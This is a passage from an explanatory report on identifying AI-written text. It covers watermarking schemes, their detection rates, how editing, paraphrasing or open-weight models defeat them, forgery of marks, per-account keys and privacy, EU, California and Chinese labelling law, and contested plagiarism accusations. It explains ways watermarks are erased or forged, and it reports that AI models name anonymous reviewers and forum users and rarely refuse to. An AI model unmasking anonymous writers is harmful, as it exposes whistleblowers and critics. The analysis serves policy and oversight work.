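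Repeated choices can also reveal the watermark. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a program that avoids this. It leaves a text unmarked until the opening contains enough random choices to be practically unique, then uses that opening to start the pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text with any realistic amount of computing, however many answers they request. Edits could easily break this watermark, but Christ and Gunn later designed one that tolerates random changes to a fixed proportion of the text.

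### SynthID-Text and its live test

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, picks each word by a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities, often including duplicates, and pairs them up. In each round, it assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1 based on the key and the preceding words. The candidate with the higher number advances, and a random draw settles ties. The detector recalculates these values for the words in a text and checks whether they include more 1s than chance would produce.

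In a single round, SynthID-Text might draw two candidates from "overcast" and "grey", with a 50% chance of each word per draw. If only "overcast" has a 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so it has a 75% chance. If only "grey" has a 1, "overcast" has a 25% chance, and if the values are equal it has a 50% chance. These chances average to 50%, so the model's probabilities are unchanged overall. But the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for unmarked text. SynthID-Text also has a mode with a stronger signal that doesn't keep the average unchanged.

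DeepMind tested the effect on quality by watermarking part of Gemini's live traffic and comparing users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's summary, the shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a controlled study also saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence against any large loss, although thumbs ratings are too crude to detect slightly worse word choices.

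In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) considers any such loss unacceptable. He took Anthropic's promise of unchanged quality literally and was angry to learn that the watermark works through word choice. His objection has force against green lists, which make some words more likely than the model would. It is weaker against a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities on average, because the user gets a different draw from the same probabilities, which may be better or worse than the one it replaced. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Anthropic hasn't published the exact production settings, so outsiders can't verify which kind of scheme Claude uses.

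### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, limits how much of the randomness the key controls. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), its first author, Xiang Li, explains the idea with a sentence about the weather that could end in "warm" or "cold", each with a 50% chance. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, and both words remain possible under any single key.

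A model's freedom in choosing a word can be measured as entropy. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so this watermark uses 12% of the model's freedom at that point. Aaronson's scheme uses all of it. In textGrain, the developer sets a limit for this percentage, which is called the entropy budget.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain's basic form is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when the text is both predictable and heavily edited. Their results describe detection as texts grow very long, but a text of 10,000 tokens gives a rough illustration. If the model's most likely token always has a probability of 99%, textGrain's watermark would be at the limit of detectability even with no editing, while Aaronson's would reach that limit only when about nine-tenths of the marked tokens had lost their signal. The weakness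 comes from textGrain's particular construction, since they give an example of another scheme that uses up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

### Short, predictable and edited text

Every illustrates the problem of length with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily be swapped for others. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in the unmarked one. But seven or more would match by chance about 3.5% of the time, so no test of that paragraph could be convincing.

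Predictable text has the same problem at any length. Anthropic notes that the only correct word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*" is "Mathematica", so a watermark has no choice to influence. Code and mathematics contain many such points. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) designed the watermarks in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* specifically for them. They report that a single token has a probability above 0.5 in more than 90% of a language model's choices.

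The signal weakens quickly as the next word becomes more predictable. In the single tournament round, when two words are equally likely, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of carrying a 1. If their probabilities are 95% and 5%, that chance falls to 52.4%, and the detector needs about 28 times as much text for equally strong evidence.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Fan report the detection rates that OpenAI has published for textGrain. All are for a target false positive rate of 1%.

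| Text | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, before any word changes | 92% |
| The same after synonyms replaced 10% of the tokens | 66% |
| The same after synonyms replaced 25% | 17% |

Changing words in a watermarked text weakens detection disproportionately because one change can affect several scores. In a scheme that uses the four preceding tokens, each score depends on five tokens: the token itself and the four before it. If 10% of tokens change at random, about 59% of the scores stay unchanged, and if 25% change, about 24% do. *EntroBench* (2026) found that ordinary user behaviour can substantially weaken watermarks even when users aren't trying to evade detection.

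A false positive rate of 1% would also be too high for many purposes. If textGrain's scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the rate to 0.01% would reduce detection of the 400-token psychology texts from 95% to roughly 60%. Pangram's style detector did much better than that in Desai and colleagues' tests, so a good style detector may catch more ordinary, unedited chatbot prose than this watermark does. The watermark's advantage is that its false positive rate doesn't depend on who the human writers are.

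The watermarks described here can't be enforced on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and better statistics can't change that. The program that draws the tokens adds the watermark, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn it off. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu, Li and colleagues trained models to produce a watermark themselves, but it faded when the models were trained further on ordinary text.

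### Proofs that watermarks can fail

Sadasivan and colleagues extended their limit on detecting unmarked text to watermarked text that a program has paraphrased. They consider a program whose rewrites are statistically close to the ones people would produce. If the total variation distance between the program's rewrites and people's is 0.05, a watermark detector that almost never flags people's rewrites will catch only about 5% of the program's.

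Zhang, Edelman and colleagues reached a more general conclusion in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They assume a user can tell whether an altered answer is as good as the original, and can make small changes that often preserve quality and, if repeated, could lead to any other good answer. Under those assumptions, no watermark is "strong", meaning that a determined user with limited computing power can erase it without much loss of quality, even without knowing the scheme or the key.

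The proofs are sound, but their importance depends on their assumptions and on the watermark's purpose. Judging whether a long legal argument is still correct after many changes, for example, may be nearly as hard as writing it. Zhang and colleagues also accept that there can be weaker watermarks that resist only some kinds of alteration. These may be enough for a provider that mainly wants to mark the output of people who aren't trying to hide its origin.

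Real paraphrases also tend to keep fragments of the original. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The watermark was still detectable from 800 tokens of text on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. This is consistent with Sadasivan and colleagues' result, which requires rewrites close to what people would write independently of the original wording.

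Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word will remove its watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if the question is who chose the words. But the watermark would not help a teacher find out where the ideas in a completely reworded essay came from.

### Forgery and control of the key

The calculated false positive rate assumes that people writing without the key aren't deliberately imitating the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an observer with enough marked text could learn part of a simple green-list pattern, then write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the model. In a study of ways to mark AI text, the European Commission (2026) counted the difficulty of learning and forging a mark as part of a technique's reliability.

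A match may be misleading even without forgery. A colleague could ask Claude to rewrite a complaint that Dana wrote alone, and the result would carry a genuine watermark. Anthropic says its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Li made a similar point to Fan about textGrain, which can provide a lead but can't measure how much of a text is AI-generated.

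Most schemes use the same key to plant the pattern and to test for it, so a provider that published its key would enable others to forge the watermark. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that laboratories tightly control both their keys and their detectors. A student accused because of a watermark would therefore have to trust the provider or an approved organisation. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) proposes planting a digital signature instead, which anyone can check but only the provider can create.

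### Which providers watermark text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every, and Information Age reports that the company now marks most of its AI-generated text. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, announced its watermark in August 2026. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe, where the law requires providers to mark AI-generated text.

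OpenAI has been more cautious. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that developers anywhere could switch textGrain on for some models from that day, and that OpenAI planned to add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. It remains off by default elsewhere.

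Mistral, a French laboratory, published its own watermarking scheme in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026. The scheme builds on Aaronson's method but uses several secret keys, so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Few people can run these tests. Anthropic offers its detector privately to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and says it keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of errors. A reader with an anonymous text would also need a separate test for each provider. With ten tests, each at a false positive rate of 1%, nearly 10% of human texts would match at least one.

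### From one key to many

If a provider uses a different key for each model, the same test can attribute a text to a particular model. This could help where style fails, as when Fable mistook most of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* by Bahri and Wieting (2026) describes a scheme that needs only the ability to request text from a model and can combine several keys. A company that builds a product on another company's model could therefore add its own watermark to the model-maker's.

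Watermarks might also provide evidence of distillation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark, and that these could be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Such evidence would be more specific than a resemblance in style, but it couldn't reveal distillation from text that predates the watermark.

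If the provider gave each user a separate key, it could attribute text to an account by testing the text against every key. More keys mean more chances of an accidental match, so the threshold has to rise with the number of keys, but only slowly. The table shows how long the text must be for the provider to find the right key 95% of the time, with at most a 1% chance that any wrong key also matches. It assumes that 65% of the marked tokens are green, as in the worked example.

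| Keys to tell apart | Tokens needed | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 130 |
| 5 | 220 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 285 |
| 1 million | 570 | 430 |
| 8 billion | 820 | 615 |

An unedited text about as long as the 600-word office complaint would be almost long enough to identify one account even if everyone in the world had one. Going from a thousand users to a million adds only 190 tokens to the length needed, because each extra token reduces the chance of an accidental match by a roughly constant factor. If editing reduced the green share to 57.5%, every length in the table would increase about fourfold.

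Testing billions of keys would be slow, so researchers have designed watermarks that encode a message, such as an account number. At a green share of 65%, each token can carry at most about 0.066 bits, so the 33 bits needed to identify one of eight billion accounts would take at least 500 tokens. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits per token such schemes can carry. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) is designed to make every message equally easy to detect. Otherwise, some users would be easier to trace than others simply because of their account numbers.

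Identifying an account by its watermark would take less text than identifying a person by style usually does, and it would work for people who have never published anything. But it would work only for text the model wrote, and it would identify the account rather than the person using it. If Dana and Lee share a login, the watermark can't show which of them generated the text.

User-specific watermarks could seriously harm privacy. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a complaint about their employer may be relying on its prose to hide their own style. With such a watermark, anyone who obtained the keys and account records, perhaps through a court order or a leak, could trace the complaint to that person's account. A provider that keeps chat logs can already search them for matching text, but a watermark would remain in every copy after the provider deleted the logs.

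Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat, and OpenAI says its detector reports only whether a text carries an OpenAI watermark. Users largely have to trust these claims, because a well-designed watermark is invisible to anyone without the key, whether it identifies a company or a customer.

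## What oversight can rest on provenance

The strength of evidence needed about a text's origin depends on how that evidence will be used. A university deciding whether to punish a student needs stronger evidence than a researcher counting machine-written web pages, because a mistake would do much more harm.

### The errors each decision can bear

No regulator has set limits for the decisions below. The last column follows from what each mistake costs.

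| Decision | A false flag means | A miss means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how much of the web is machine-written | The count is too high | The count is too low | Error rates measured on similar text |
| Filtering training data | A human page is lost | A machine page stays in | Errors of a few per cent are usually tolerable |
| Labelling published text | Readers distrust an honest writer | Readers don't learn that a model wrote it | A false positive rate far below 1%, and a way to appeal |
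| Tracing a harmful text to a provider | Investigators ask the wrong company | They lose the trail | A lead, if the provider can check its records |
| Penalising a person | An innocent person suffers | A rule-breaker escapes | Evidence beyond any detector's score |

An estimate can survive a high error rate because its errors can be subtracted. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and flags 2,840 pages out of 10,000. If *p* is the true machine-written share, the flagged share should be 0.90*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

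p = (0.284 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.30

So about 3,000 pages were machine-written. The detector missed 300 of them and wrongly flagged 140 human-written pages. The calculation gives these totals but can't identify the 140 pages, so it doesn't help the people who wrote them. Running the detector again doesn't help either, because it will usually make the same mistake on the same text.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. With 10,000 pages, chance alone moves the estimate by about one percentage point either way. But if the detector catches only 70% of machine text of this kind, the same 2,840 flags imply a share of 39%. Estimates of small shares are even more sensitive to errors in these rates. If the detector flags 2.5% of pages, the formula gives a share of 0.6%, but a true false positive rate of 2.5% would mean there was no machine text.

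Filtering training data tolerates errors for a different reason: nobody needs every page. Deleting all the flagged pages in the example would cut the machine-written share from 30% to about 4% and remove 2% of the human pages. That loss is acceptable unless it falls mostly on one group, such as second-language writers, because the next model would then be trained on less of their writing.

None of this applies to accusing a writer of using machine text. Desai and colleagues consider a near-zero false positive rate essential for any serious detector, because a false accusation is far worse than missing some machine text.

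### Four kinds of evidence

Style detection and watermarks are two ways to learn where a text came from. Providers can also attach signed metadata to a file or keep logs of what their models wrote.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | Text copied and pasted elsewhere | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style detection | Nobody, once someone has trained a detector | Still works | Covered, if they write like models the detector knows |
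| Watermark | The provider, which adds the mark and controls the test | Keeps the mark, which editing weakens | Users can switch it off |
| Signed metadata | The provider, and every program that handles the file | Loses the metadata | Users can leave it out |
| Provider's logs | The provider, which must keep and search them | Still matches the log | Covered only when a company runs the model as a service |

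Signed metadata lets people detect changes to a file. A program calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It records how the file was made and signs both with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature. Anthropic attaches such records, called Content Credentials, to files such as images and offers a free public checker for them, whereas only approved organisations can test for its text watermark. A person's writing style can't accidentally produce a valid signature. But taking a screenshot or changing the file's format removes the metadata, and a complaint pasted into a message board has no file to carry it.

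A missing mark therefore proves very little. The same is true of a missing text watermark, since *Watermarking* (2026) notes that someone may have removed it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that marks can also conflict, because after someone edits a file, its metadata may contradict the watermark in its text.

Editing should interfere less with log matching than with a watermark. Suppose a provider stores every eight-word sequence that its model writes. The 600-word office complaint contains 593 of them. If Dana changes 10% of the words at random, each sequence has a 43% chance of surviving, so about 255 remain. Changing a quarter of the words still leaves about 59, and dozens of matches with one logged answer are very unlikely to occur by chance. A thorough paraphrase would still defeat the search.

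A full log also contains the prompt, which no other source does. It could show whether Dana asked for a complaint or pasted in a finished one for proofreading. But keeping full logs creates a searchable archive of private conversations. A provider could protect users better by storing only hashes of the sequences, though it then couldn't recover the prompt.

Someone accused on the basis of a watermark or log has to rely on the provider's word. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the scheme on which Anthropic based its watermark, on two small open models. At a false positive rate of 1%, their simple detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. On code it was barely better than chance. Anthropic's own settings and detector may do better, but outsiders can't check. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release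 matched text with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and give accredited auditors access. Those demands seem reasonable for any watermark used against a named individual.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has expired. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

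The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out several exceptions for text. Providers need not mark:

- very short output, such as single words or captions;
- source code, including its comments;
- messages that pass only between machines;
- grammar correction, light polishing and translation.

Summaries do need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered, which would make the weakness of watermarks in code a legal problem, but the Commission's reading removes that problem. Anthropic marks more text than it legally has to, since text that Claude only proofread or translated can also carry its watermark.

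A company that offers a complete open-source chatbot has to mark its output, but the Commission only encourages those who publish just the model to do so. The gap in the table above therefore remains.

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must visibly disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review, and the exemption is lost if AI substantially changes the text after the review. The duty doesn't cover students who use AI for homework.

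The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by 2 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the code calls for providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, while fingerprinting and logging are optional. An earlier draft suggested logging for cases such as text, where, as Mondaq reports, both the metadata and the watermark may be unreliable.

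Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) objected that the law gives no working definition of these words. The Commission's later guidelines describe each one but set no maximum error rate, so a provider might satisfy the law with a watermark far too weak to support an accusation. The guidelines also say that people should be able to check a text they come across, which is hard to reconcile with detectors that only approved organisations may use.

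California's AI Transparency Act does much less for text. According to TechInformed, its duties cover images, video and audio, but not text, even when the same system produces it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, whose providers must offer a free detection tool. Hidden disclosures must, where feasible, give the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. From 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2025), sites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures. That rule could cover open models on the sites where people download them, but not the text those models produce. Lawmakers were already discussing changes to the Act when it took effect.

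China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Services must generally add a visible notice to generated text that might mislead the public, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and tell readers that a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of it, depending on the evidence. These grades reflect uncertainty better than a yes-or-no label. A user may ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

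### Three accusations

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and people mocked the magazine for doing so. Desai and colleagues report that the author was cleared of misconduct before winning. They argue that *Granta* was "just a few months early" rather than naive, because the newest models match specialised detectors.

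That defence is only partly convincing. *Granta* needed the error rate of the model it asked in May, not of models released in the autumn. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, screening 8,000 honest entries would wrongly flag about eight on average.

The French case did more damage. On 21 September 2026, an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed that a model had written nearly all of *C'était ça ou mourir*, the successful first novel of the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, and posted screenshots from Pangram as evidence. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) reports that newsrooms tried other detectors and got conflicting results, and that within days the Goncourt Academy removed the book from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize. Orélien denies the accusation and says he wrote the novel himself.

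De Vignemont considers Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 too high to ignore, but if that rate is accurate, a flag is strong evidence. Somebody who tested 500 human-written novels would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any false flag. However, the rate is an average over many kinds of writing, and the rate for literary French may be quite different. The conflict between detectors doesn't clear Orélien, since some detectors are much worse than others. A flag also can't show whether a model invented the story or heavily reworked Orélien's own draft. Drafts and correspondence with an editor would be better evidence of that than a fifth detector.

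The case also shows how selective testing can be unfair even when a detector works. *Le Figaro* identified the person behind the account as Samuel Fitoussi, one of its own columnists and a critic of "woke" culture. Fitoussi said he had worked with four others. De Vignemont argues that they had political reasons to bring down a Black immigrant's novel about migration. Motive affects whose text gets tested, even though it doesn't change what a detector finds there. The Academy later had the other 15 shortlisted books checked. Its president said they had passed, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs" in books he did not name, so outsiders can't tell what threshold the Academy applied.

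In an earlier case, in 2023, the University of California, Davis, investigated a student after Turnitin, a company that checks student work, flagged a paper as machine-written. *Rolling Stone* reported that the student supplied time-stamped drafts and that the university dropped the charge. The student still expected to have to mention the investigation when applying to law school. A cheat could fake such drafts by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay, but they are evidence of how this particular paper was written, whereas a detector's score only compares the paper with other people's writing.

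### Tools that name people

Whistleblowers face close to the worst conditions for staying anonymous, because attribution works best with a short, nearly complete list of suspects and plenty of reference samples from each. If only five employees knew about a problem, their manager has that list and years of each one's emails. In a similar example from a reader's comment on Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, someone who anonymously adds details about misconduct at a professional conference may be one of only 50 or 100 people who could have written them.

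Writers used to be safer when there was no such list of suspects, because searching among millions of people took too much work. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this "practical obscurity" no longer protects pseudonymous users. Their AI agent re-identified forum users and people who had taken part in Anthropic Interviewer, a research project in which an AI conducts the interviews. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In Desai and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether texts were human or machine-written for $27 per 1,000 documents, and the prompt for naming an author was nearly the same.

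Claude Fable 5.2 named more than half of the anonymous conference reviewers in that study, and reviewers who expect to be identified may avoid criticising powerful colleagues. Wrong answers are also dangerous. On public texts, 0.3% of Fable's answers, or about 30 in every 10,000, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. The rate was 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same kind of mistake is possible without AI. Techdirt describes a *New York Times* investigation that used language and circumstantial evidence to name Adam Back as the inventor of Bitcoin, which Back denies.

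Defences against attribution are weak. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. Developers could train their models to refuse. Anyone running an open-weight model could get round that, but DeepSeek, the open-weight model they tested, named only 5% of the conference reviewers. Refusals by the leading laboratories' models would therefore protect many people for now.

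The other obvious defence is to have a chatbot rewrite the text, which hides part of the writer's style. But rewriting also makes the text look machine-written and may add a watermark. If Dana's company ignores complaints that a detector flags as machine-written, Dana has to choose between being identifiable and being ignored. Any organisation that wants anonymous reports should therefore accept machine-written ones.

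EU law gives some protection against marks that identify people. The Commission says that marking focuses on how a text was created, "not on who created the content", and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. That guidance applies to providers, but it doesn't address a manager who pastes an anonymous complaint into a chatbot and asks who wrote it.

### Judging the content or the conduct

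One response to these errors is to stop asking who wrote a text. A defamatory article harms its victim whether a person or a model drafted it, and the soundness of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. The Commission takes this view of illegal content, holding that a label showing that AI made something should not influence the decision on whether it is unlawful. The exemption for edited text follows similar reasoning, because readers can hold someone responsible even if they never learn that a model wrote the words.

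Relying on marks also tends to flag the wrong people. A letter that an honest person polishes with Claude gets a watermark, while a fraudster can use an open-weight model that adds none. If readers come to treat unmarked text as human, they will trust the fraudster's text more than they should.

The argument for provenance is strongest when the rule concerns how a text was produced. An examination tests what a student can do unaided, and the quality of an essay doesn't show whether the student had help. A thousand product reviews may each be harmless and plausible, but they deceive customers if one company generated them all. Having many reviews helps investigators, who can look for a common source without being certain about any single review. Provenance also helps after a harm has occurred, because a developer whose model gave somebody dangerous instructions can't fix the fault without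 knowing that the text came from its model.

Even in these cases, an institution can often get better evidence than the finished text. A teacher can watch students write, or ask them to explain what they wrote. The Commission's guidelines require disclosure at the start, so an AI agent that contacts a person should reveal that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Messages that agents send only to one another need no mark. Anyone overseeing those exchanges would do better to record which agent sent each message than to infer it later from the style.
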